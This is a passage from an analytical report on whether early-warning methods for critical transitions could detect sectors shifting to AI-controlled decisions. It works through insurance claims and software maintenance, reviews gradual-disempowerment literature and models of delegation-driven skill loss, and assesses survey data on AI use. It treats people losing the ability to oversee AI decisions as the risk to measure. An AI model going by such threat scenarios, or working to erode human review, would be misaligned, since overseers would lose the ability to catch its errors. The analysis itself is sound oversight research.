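When events are dated, researchers can find a group of variables using data from before some events and test it on others, as Ito and colleagues did. The date must mark the start of the transition, since a late date makes any warning look earlier than it was. It also helps to set the date by a rule that everyone can apply, such as a fall of 3 per cent. Long calm periods are just as important, because researchers need them to count false alarms, and most health departments and stock exchanges already have records of them.

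## What the method assumes about a shift to AI-controlled functions

A shift toward AI-controlled functions is a harder case than an epidemic or a market crash, because there are no past examples to test a warning on and nobody knows whether the shift would involve a threshold. No published study appears to have applied the DNB method to it. An argument that the method could name the leading sectors needs five premises:

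1. The shift has a threshold and is not just steady growth.
2. Sectors now fluctuate around a human-controlled equilibrium that changes slowly compared with their recovery from disturbances.
3. The measured variable tracks who decides, not merely who uses AI.
4. The slow mode is visible in only a few sectors, although all of them buy from the same few model suppliers.
5. A policymaker needs to know which sector shows the signal first.

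Insurance claims and software maintenance can serve as examples. In each, the variable here is the share of cases that an AI system decides without a human. A case is a claim to pay or refuse, or a code change to release. If the premises held, the theory's terms would mean roughly the following.

| | Insurance claims | Software maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation | After a storm, an insurer lets its AI system settle more claims than usual | During a rush of security fixes, a company releases more changes without human review |
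| Recovery | The share falls back as claims handlers clear the backlog | The share falls back as engineers resume their reviews |
| Slowing | Each backlog lasts longer because fewer experienced handlers remain | Reviews resume later because fewer engineers know the code |
| Tipping | Handlers can no longer take the claims back, and the AI system settles nearly all of them | Nobody can judge the changes any more, and nearly all go out without review |

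### A threshold or steady growth

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society in many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. As AI replaces people, this dependence weakens, and changes in one system spread to the others. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that gain from automation can spend the money on influencing the state. People and firms also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

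Feedbacks like these can create a threshold, but they don't have to. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of tipping points among their open research questions. They expect the loss of influence to be effectively irreversible, but a loss can be irreversible without crossing a threshold. For example, if insurers never replace the claims handlers who retire, the loss is irreversible but steady.

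The accumulative risk hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is closer to the theory of slow recovery. It holds that many smaller disruptions could weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh asks which early-warning signals would show that negative feedback, the responses that counteract a disturbance, can no longer contain an escalating process. Critical slowing down is a natural candidate, but it could reveal only the weakening, not when the trigger would occur. In her scenario, the trigger is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents.

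Much of the disagreement between people who expect a threshold and people who expect continuous change comes down to the strength of the feedback. In a minimal model, insurers reconsider at every step how many claims to hand over, and the share x that the AI system settles becomes

x(t+1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b x(t))).

Here a is the appeal of AI control when nobody else has adopted it, and b is how much this appeal grows as the share rises from 0 to 1. Near an equilibrium, the share of a deviation that survives each step is

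λ = b x(1 − x).

Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, λ can reach 1 only if b is at least 4. With b = 2, the share rises smoothly as AI becomes more attractive, and λ never exceeds 0.5. With b = 6, the share rises gradually to 21 per cent as a increases to −2.59, then jumps to 96 per cent. It falls back only when a drops to −3.41.

People who expect a threshold can argue that several feedbacks together make b large. Handlers who stop deciding claims get worse at it, insurers that keep their handlers have higher costs than their rivals, and checking the AI's work becomes unusual. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models the last of these as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by delegating with little checking but everyone ends up with lower standards of knowledge. An engineer who reviews every change carefully looks slow next to colleagues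 who don't, so the habit of not checking can sustain itself.

One reason to expect continuous change is that firms differ. Even if every insurer has its own threshold, a thousand insurers with different thresholds together produce a smooth curve, unless they strongly influence one another. Some feedbacks also work against the shift, since wrongly refused claims lead to lawsuits and managers bring reviewers back after a bad software failure. Finally, rapid change is not evidence of a threshold. If the AI-controlled share x grows at the rate g x(1 − x), it rises from 10 to 90 per cent in 4.4/g years, which is just over two years when g = 2 per year. Yet in this model, once AI is worth using, the share grows from any starting level. There is then no stable human-controlled state left to lose, and any slowing of recovery happened before the growth began.

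### The enrichment paradox

A model with an explicit threshold comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. It follows human capability H and the share of tasks D that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

People learn from the tasks they do themselves and forget when they delegate. They delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own, and when others delegate. The small constant ε lets them relearn a skill they have lost completely.

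In simulations with 100 people, average capability stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80, but it is 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore place the threshold near 0.85. They call it a paradox that better AI can destabilise the partnership between people and AI.

The equations themselves have a different threshold, K = 1, below which the fully human state (H = 1, D = 0) is stable and a small rise in delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K). Recovery does slow as AI improves, as the DNB method requires, but the rate at K = 0.85 is still half the rate at K = 0.70 and far from zero. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random fluctuations that push people across the border between the two stable states.

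The starting point of the simulations may matter just as much. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. At K = 0.85 the AI is already better than the average person, so average delegation tends to grow from the first step even without random fluctuations. According to the supplement, a population that starts with a capability of 0.95 and delegates almost nothing keeps nearly all its capability for every K below 1. The collapse at K = 0.85 may therefore show a population moving away from an unfavourable start, whereas early-warning signals concern a system that has settled near an equilibrium.

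The evidence for the model mostly concerns forgetting. Park and colleagues cite a 21 per cent relative decline in how often endoscopists detected adenomas, a type of bowel growth, when working without AI after 12 weeks of using it. They also fit the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries and explain 95 per cent of the variation with three parameters. But this fit represents delegation by each country's internet use, which falling skill does not affect, so it leaves out the feedback that creates the threshold. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

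The claim that recovery would be extremely slow also needs correcting. The supplement says that a population with no capability would need about 2,000 time units without AI to return to half capability. Solving the first equation with the stated values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, gives about 92 time units, less than half the length of a simulation. Dependence could still be hard to escape, because full delegation remains stable in this model for any K above zero. People would have to give up AI, or be forced to practise without it, before they could relearn anything.

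In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to gradual scenarios in general, and argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh use only feedbacks that make the danger worse and treat the public as passive. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Writers Guild of America, which demanded protection against AI in 2023, and expects the United States, Europe and China to follow different paths. The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks such as regulation and redistribution, but mainly to argue that they can backfire.

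Jedlička also expects change to be uneven, with reversals, divergence between countries and sudden conflict. This raises another problem for the DNB method. If the abrupt event is a public revolt against automated claims decisions, the threshold lies in people's willingness to tolerate them, and data on how insurers settle claims might show nothing unusual beforehand.

### Whether sectors are near an equilibrium

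Even if a threshold exists, the early-warning signals are reliable only if the sector has had time to get close to equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium share of claims that AI settles rises by 2 percentage points a month. If a claims department adjusts with a time constant of 12 months, because it has to hire, train or dismiss people, its actual share will trail the equilibrium by about 24 points rather than fluctuate around it. A software company that can change its release rules within a week would be only half a point behind an equilibrium that moved at the same rate.

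Software maintenance also has a part that changes slowly, which is engineers' knowledge of the code. A manager can restore human review in a day, but engineers who haven't read the code for a year may need months before their reviews are useful. An analyst who measures only the share of changes reviewed would see fast recovery while the company loses its ability to review them.

AI capability can also jump. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by human scores, and get 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both dated March 2023. If the threshold were at 0.85, a firm that switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have crossed it in a single update, with no time for a warning. Their simulations hold K fixed, and they acknowledge that in reality the threshold problem would keep moving.

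Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) shows how a person can tip into losing a skill without any equilibrium becoming unstable. It models a learner with a level of skill and a tendency to rely on AI. If reliance is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If reliance grows whenever the AI does better than the learner, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no reliance, and no skill with full reliance. Better AI moves the border between them so that more starting points lead to the loss of skill, but both outcomes remain stable.

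A trainee claims handler may be halfway to full skill and already use AI for some claims. If the insurer installs a better system, the border between the states that lead to full skill and those that lead to full reliance on AI can move past the trainee, even though nothing about the trainee has changed. The trainee then drifts toward full reliance. The trainee was never near an equilibrium, so the method has no fluctuations around one to measure.

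In the same model, an experienced handler's reliance on AI might give a warning, because it recovers more slowly from a small rise when the AI is more skilled. Near full handler skill, the rise fades at the rate κ(1 − θₐ)², where θₐ is the AI's skill and κ sets how fast reliance adapts. With κ = 3, this rate falls from 0.75 to 0.03 as θₐ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Slow recovery of the handler's skill would not be a useful signal, because a small shortfall in skill always recovers slowly. Without reliance on AI, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 10 time units to halve and one of 0.01 takes about 100, however good the AI is.

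Both models also place the human-controlled equilibrium at zero delegation, where fluctuations can only be upward. Real shares close to zero have a related problem, because their random variation grows as the share rises, even if recovery has not slowed. If each of 1,000 weekly claims has a 2 per cent probability of being settled by an AI system, chance alone gives the weekly share a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. At 20 per cent, the standard deviation is 1.26 points, almost three times as large.

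### Who decides the case

An insurer can use AI on every claim while people still make all the decisions, for example if the system only summarises documents. A handler can also sign every decision even though the system has in effect made it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that formal authority could persist while effective influence disappears. In politics, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend.

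The rate at which people approve AI recommendations is a poor measure of who decides, because it can barely change when people lose control. Suppose the system is wrong about 5 per cent of claims. Handlers who catch every error approve 95 per cent of its recommendations, and handlers who check nothing approve 100 per cent. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42 per cent of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. If handlers accepted the same share of errors, they would approve 97 per cent. The approval rate differs by only five percentage points between careful control and none, and this difference shrinks as the system improves. How often people catch errors would be a better measure, but it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

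Counting human workers is no better a way to track the shift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that human workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. These teams could win on efficiency even if their work reflects human values less well. A software company might therefore keep all its engineers throughout the shift, while their role changes from judging code to passing it on.

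Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These measures are much closer to the third premise than figures on AI use. But somebody still has to judge what "mainly" means, and in the same paper Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from a harmful loss of influence as an unsolved problem.

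A poor measure of AI control can make the DNB conditions hold or fail with no change in who decides. For example, the use of AI may fluctuate because a supplier changes its prices, while the same people go on deciding the claims. If a new law requires a human signature on every refusal, the recorded share of AI-controlled refusals drops to zero immediately, even if handlers sign whatever the system produces.

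### A few leading sectors and the same suppliers

Sectors could lose stability one at a time. Kasirzadeh assumes that AI disruptions first spread within particular clusters of society and only later combine. On the tests that Park and colleagues use, GPT-4 matched the human level in medicine but reached only 0.67 in coding. By April 2025 these differences had narrowed, with GPT-4.1 scoring between 0.91 and 1.00 on all four tests. But what firms hand over to AI also depends on liability, regulation and the consequences of mistakes, which still differ greatly between an insurer and a software company.

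*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a scenario in which human agency in the economy, politics and culture decays at the same time. All three would then carry the slow mode, and no sector would stand out. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point, because people form there the values with which they govern the economy and the state. If that is right, an analyst who compares only economic sectors leaves out the most important variable. Neither paper measures how fast the different systems recover, so their claims challenge the fourth premise but do not refute it.

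An outsider's loading depends heavily on which sector leads. If a single leading sector has a loading of 1 and influences a second sector with weight c, the second sector's loading is c / (λ₁ − a), where a is the share of its own deviation that the second sector keeps at each step. The following monthly values are invented, with λ₁ = 0.95 in both cases.

| Leading sector | Other sector | Weight c | Share kept, a | Loading of the other sector |
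|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Software maintenance | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Software maintenance | Insurance claims | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 |

A transition led by insurance would be easy to identify, because insurance has little effect on how companies maintain their software and software teams can adjust quickly. But insurers run on software. If AI took over software maintenance, the systems that process claims might change too, and claims departments adjust slowly. Insurance would then join the dominant group with a loading as large as that of software maintenance. The method would therefore be best at isolating a sector that few others depend on, and would have the most difficulty separating the most influential sectors from those they affect.

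Shared suppliers add a second difficulty. When a widely used model fails for a day, insurance claims and code changes go back to humans at once, and the two sectors become correlated even if neither affects the other. This raises the correlation between a real leading group and the variables outside it, which can hide the group. A failure in a product that only insurers use can instead produce a false group, as in the example of a shared shock.

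A supplier's new model changes conditions for all its customers at once. Several sectors may therefore approach their thresholds together, and a search for one leading group could miss the rest. When Park and colleagues extend their model to two skills, they find that people can make up for losing one skill by putting the freed time into the other, but that both skills collapse when AI becomes good at both. One sector could therefore lead another, but only briefly.

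### What a policymaker needs to know

Even if the first four premises hold and the signal appears first in insurance claims, a regulator would still have to ask how much harm a loss of human control would do there and how hard it would be to reverse. An insurer might be able to train new claims handlers in two years. Software maintenance may deserve attention first, even if it tips later and its signal is weaker, if nobody can rebuild the lost knowledge of the code.

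The first sector to show the signal may also be responding to a change elsewhere. If insurers hand claims processing to AI because AI-maintained software makes this cheap, restricting insurers would not remove the cause. *Memetic Capture* would direct the regulator to culture instead, but the order of the signals cannot test that causal claim.

An intervention in the leading sector can create problems elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that redistributes AI profits to people who have lost their income. This protects them economically but makes them dependent on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. A regulator who looked only at the sector with the strongest signal might count this as a success.

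Some remedies don't require knowing which sector leads. In the simulations by Park and colleagues at K = 0.90, requiring people to do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI raises their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40 per cent raises it to 0.53. These numbers depend on the model, but insurers and software companies could both reserve some cases for people without waiting for a signal. Knowing which sector leads matters more for remedies that are too expensive or disruptive to use everywhere.

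Announcing that a shift is coming could change whether it happens. Jedlička uses the term social singularity for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough, and compares such expectations to a rumour that causes a run on a sound bank. If a regulator names insurance as the sector about to shift to AI control, some insurers may automate faster so as not to fall behind. Claims handlers may leave the profession, or organise and win a guarantee that people will go on deciding claims. The method will look accurate if the announcement causes the shift, but will seem to have raised a false alarm if the announcement prevents it.

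## Whether data on AI use by sector could reveal a leading group

To find a leading group of sectors, an analyst would need frequent data on many sectors, all collected with the same question. Several series report AI use by sector or occupation, but their compilers wanted to measure how widely people use AI, and none of the series records who makes the decisions.

### The available series

The most frequent series comes from the US Census Bureau's survey of business conditions. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in six panels. A different panel answers every two weeks, so each business answers every 12 weeks for a year. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and about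 14 per cent in retail were using AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8 per cent of all firms.

The Ramp AI Index uses company spending to estimate the share of firms that pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that this share was above half in September 2026. The index covers businesses that use Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, and it leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. Information and finance also rank first and second in this index.

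| Series | Frequency | Length | Breakdown | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census survey | Every two weeks | Since September 2023, with three wordings | Up to 20 sectors | Whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks |
| Ramp AI Index | Monthly | Since 2023 | 7 industries | Whether a firm paid for AI |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Monthly figures, latest edition June 2026 | Continuous since spring 2026, single weeks before | Occupations | What people use Claude for and how much it decides |

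The measured level of AI use depends heavily on the survey question and on how firms are counted. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight.

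European data are less suitable. Britain's Office for National Statistics surveys businesses every two weeks, but its questionnaire of 17 November 2025 has no section on AI (ONS, 2025). The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers how often firms use AI and in which business areas, but even if repeated every year, it would produce only ten readings in a decade.

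The Anthropic Economic Index, which analyses conversations with Claude models, comes closest to measuring whether the person or the AI decides. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rates how much Claude decides on its own in each conversation, from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for longer independent tasks, than in ordinary chats and Cowork, another Claude product. For example, people producing a blog post typically go through 13 rounds with Claude in chat or Cowork, but write a single prompt in Claude Code. A firm would answer yes to the Census question in both cases.

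The rating does not show whether anyone checked the finished post. The index also covers only one supplier, Anthropic, so its averages can change when the mix of Claude users changes, even if each user delegates as much as before. Anthropic reports that its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work.

Records from inside a firm can show more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The share of this output that employees read would be a better measure of human control than agent hours, and a firm could track it weekly. But the study covers only one company, which also develops the AI.

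### Three questions in one series

The Census series on AI use starts at 3.7 per cent of firms in September 2023 and reaches about 10 per cent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions" and the share rose at once to about 18 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses that the old question had missed, such as marketing and administration. Under the new wording, the share grew to about 22 per cent in July 2026 and 24.6 per cent in the first half of October.

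The rise since November 2025 is real growth in reported use, but the jump before it makes comparing variances across the wording change meaningless. Suppose the new wording raises the measured share by 8 percentage points in two sectors and by 1 point in a third, and all three otherwise fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. In a window with half its readings before the change and half after, the first two sectors each have a standard deviation of 4.1 points and a correlation of 0.94 with each other, but only 0.43 with the third. The composite index is about 9, although no firm has changed its behaviour.

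Subtracting each period's own average removes the jump but not the change in sampling error, which grows by 28 per cent when a share rises from 10 to 18 per cent and the number of responding firms stays the same. The analyst also can't use an overlap between the two questions to link the periods, because the government shutdown interrupted the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025 and the new question began four days later.

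The Census Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to adopt the term "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new question, which uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. In the first results, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Nobody has established that the new term caused the change. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share answering yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent, so whether AI use appears to have risen or fallen depends on how the analyst treats uncertain answers.

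The second wording lasted at most 24 collections. The U.S. Census Bureau also draws a new sample every year, and its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* gives 26 July 2026 as the end of one sample year. At most 18 collections therefore share both a wording and a sample.

### What a year of readings is worth

Even an uninterrupted year of data would provide little information about variance. It would contain 26 readings, which at λ = 0.9 are equivalent to about 3 independent ones by the formula for slowly recovering systems. A variance estimated from so few readings has a standard error of almost 90 per cent of its value, so a doubling of the true variance could easily go unnoticed.

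A slower sector gives even fewer independent readings. If a claims department adjusts with a time constant of 12 months, as in the earlier example, λ is about 0.96 for readings taken every two weeks, and a full year of them is equivalent to one independent reading. Even at λ = 0.9, collecting the equivalent of 30 independent readings would take 11 years, and the threshold would have to stay fixed throughout. Anthropic's hourly data don't help, because sampling more often doesn't increase the number of recovery times in a year.

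There are also far too many groups to choose from. The standard North American classification has 20 sectors, which can form 616,455 different groups of 3 to 10. If each group had a 5 per cent chance of giving a false signal, about 31,000 would give one.

Sampling error adds to the difficulty. With a random sample of 2,000 firms in each sector, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points in the information sector and 0.8 in retail, at their shares of May 2026. The information sector would appear to fluctuate 40 per cent more because its share is closer to one half. If all sectors are below one half and have samples of similar size, ranking them by sampling error gives the same order as ranking them by AI use.

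Sampling error also hides slow recovery by lowering the measured autocorrelation. Each reading comes from a different panel, so the errors in neighbouring readings are nearly independent. If true AI use in the information sector had a standard deviation of 1 point and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, a sampling error of 1.1 points would reduce the measured autocorrelation to about 0.41.

### Firms and states as repeated samples

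Disease studies use different patients in place of repeated measurements, and the Census survey covers far more firms than any of those studies has patients. But the Census question has only two useful answers, yes and no, so the average determines the spread among firms. If a share p of firms says yes, the variance is p(1 − p), which rises until half the firms use AI and then falls, regardless of how quickly firms recover from disturbances. Firms would have to report a quantity, such as the percentage of claims that an AI system settles alone, before the spread could reflect the speed of recovery.

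Data on individual firms also can't provide the correlations between sectors. A patient has a value for every gene, but an insurer has no value for the software maintenance sector, and there is no natural way to pair the insurer with a particular software company.

States could take the place of patients, because each state has both insurers and software companies. If the 50 states were independent copies of one economy, a year of data at λ = 0.9 would be equivalent to about 137 readings, enough to estimate a variance to within about 12 per cent. But the states share AI suppliers and news. If a sector's AI use has a correlation of 0.5 between any two states, the 50 states are equivalent to only about 4 independent ones, and the year of data to about 10 readings.

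The survey's sample would also be small for each combination of state and sector. Each two-weekly panel has about 200,000 businesses, an average of 200 per combination. Even if all of them answered, a share of 20 per cent would have a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

Analysts could also look for a leading function within firms. The Census Bureau added a supplement with questions about 15 business functions, including finance, customer service and research. Each firm would take the place of a patient, and its functions would take the place of genes. But firms that are keen on AI tend to use it in more functions than reluctant firms do. This lasting difference would make the functions correlate across firms even if none of the functions were becoming less stable. Removing its effect would require several answers from each firm, but the supplement ran only from November 2025 to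 February 2026, which was long enough to collect about one answer per firm.

### A fair test

With so little data, searching all possible groups for the best one would be pointless. A fair test would start with a few groups chosen in advance for reasons other than their current AI use. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the highest users in the Census supplement were information, professional services, education and finance. If an analyst chose these four and the test succeeded, the analyst could not tell whether the DNB conditions had added anything to a simple ranking by AI use. Sectors that depend heavily on one another's work would be a better choice, because under the theory, members of a leading group sustain each other's deviations.

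The analyst would also have to define the event in advance. It could be the first month in which AI systems settle more than half of a sector's cases without a human, provided the share stays above half for the following year. The analyst could not identify such a month from any of the series, so the test needs a new measurement as well as a new analysis.

Analysts disagree about the trend in responses to the original Census question. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits two straight lines to the data up to October 2025 and finds that growth increased from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, a breakpoint Poleg calls exploratory. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a recent fall of one percentage point in the share of firms using AI, weighted by employment, and interprets it as a sign of weak demand.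 Both can be right about the periods they describe.

If growth sped up as Poleg estimates, subtracting one straight line from the whole series would leave a V-shaped remainder with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Sectors that sped up at the same time would share this shape and appear highly correlated. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with several ways of removing the trend, including Poleg's two lines, and use only data available at the time of each supposed warning.

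The named groups also need placebo groups for comparison, drawn at random with the same number of sectors, similar AI use and similar sampling error. A named group should have a higher index than at least 95 per cent of the placebo groups. A second check would be to repeat the calculation on answers to a question unrelated to AI. If the group's index also rose there, the panel or the economy would be a more likely cause than AI.

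The most important comparison is with simpler methods, which already give different answers about which sector leads. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) compares five sectors in a survey of workers. Use was highest in finance and professional services, but growth over the previous year was strongest in manufacturing. A regulator would therefore identify a different leader depending on whether sectors were ranked by level or growth.

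Firms' own plans are a third alternative to the DNB method. In May 2026, about 42 per cent of firms in information, 39 per cent in finance and 17 per cent in retail expected to use AI within six months. These figures imply that use would rise most in finance, by about 5 percentage points. Such plans can be accurate. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 per cent of all firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9 per cent were using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The DNB method would be worth its extra complexity only if it predicted the order of events better than all three alternatives.

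One shift to AI control would not be enough to show whether the method works. If one of five separate groups led the shift, a random choice would identify it 20 per cent of the time. Random choices would be right in two independent shifts only 4 per cent of the time. Researchers could first try the method on earlier transfers of decisions to machines, such as automated credit scoring or share trading, if banks and exchanges have kept records of whether a person or a machine made each decision.

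### Interruptions as natural experiments

Because ordinary fluctuations provide so little information, a large disturbance with a known date could be more useful. One candidate is an interruption of AI services, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 or the suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in 2026. Italy can be compared with neighbouring countries, where ChatGPT remained available, but the ban came when few firms anywhere relied on AI. As late as September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of US firms reported using it to produce goods or services. Firms that lose one model can also switch to another, which makes the disturbance smaller than it seems.

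The Census survey would miss most interruptions because firms report whether they used AI at any time in the past two weeks. A firm that lost its AI system for three days would still answer yes. Supplier data could show the interruption hour by hour, but would mainly show how quickly customers return once the service works again.

The return of AI use after an outage is different from the return of human decision-making after a temporary rise in delegation. A claims department with invented weekly values shows how far apart the two can be. Its AI system normally settles 20 per cent of claims. Let u be the deviation from this share and h the deviation in the share of claims that experienced handlers are able to decide, both in percentage points:

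u(t+1) = 0.2u(t) − 0.4h(t),

h(t+1) = 0.95h(t) − 0.05u(t).

When handlers lose capacity, the department delegates more to AI, which slowly reduces their capacity further. The AI share is normally 20 per cent. An outage holds it at zero, and a surge in claims after a storm holds it at 40 per cent.

| Disturbance | Handlers' capacity when it ends | AI share in the fifth week afterwards |
|---|---|---|
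| One-week outage | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Ten-week outage | +8.0 | −3.8 |
| One-week surge | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Ten-week surge | −8.0 | +3.8 |

The department's dominant eigenvalue is 0.976, so the extra delegation left over from the ten-week surge takes another 28 weeks to halve. After the one-week outage, however, AI use is almost back to normal within a few weeks, because a short outage gives the handlers' capacity no time to change and so hardly excites the slow mode. An observer who saw only this recovery might wrongly conclude that the department is very stable.

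In these equations, a ten-week outage would reveal the slow mode just as well as a ten-week surge. Real departments are probably less symmetrical, because handlers who already decide most claims gain little from extra practice but can lose a lot of skill when they stop deciding. Outages also rarely last for months. So in a department still under human control, how quickly AI use returns after an outage mostly reflects how fast people can switch a tool back on. Only the return of human decisions after a period of extra delegation measures the stability of human control.

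An outage can still show how much human capacity is left. If handlers process nearly as many claims as usual while the system is down, and make no more errors, the department could take the work back. A larger backlog at each successive outage would be a clear warning, and much easier to interpret than a change in correlations between sectors.

Temporary rises in delegation are common, but usage data show only part of what happens. Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on 16 April, the day after the US filing deadline. The drop shows that the work had ended, not that tax preparers had taken decisions back from Claude. Anthropic also found in the same report that people who delegate more say they are learning as much as others, but it acknowledges that its data do not rule out a loss of skill.

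An insurer could measure recovery directly by letting its AI system settle more claims in randomly chosen teams for ten weeks, then restoring the old rules. It could give all teams some fictitious claims with known errors and record how many errors the handlers catch each week. The recovery time would be the time until the chosen teams caught as many errors as the others. If the insurer repeated this every year and the recovery time kept growing, that would be evidence of critical slowing down in the handlers' ability to catch errors. A software company could do the same with code reviews, and comparing the two would show which was losing stability faster, without having to find one group among 616,455.
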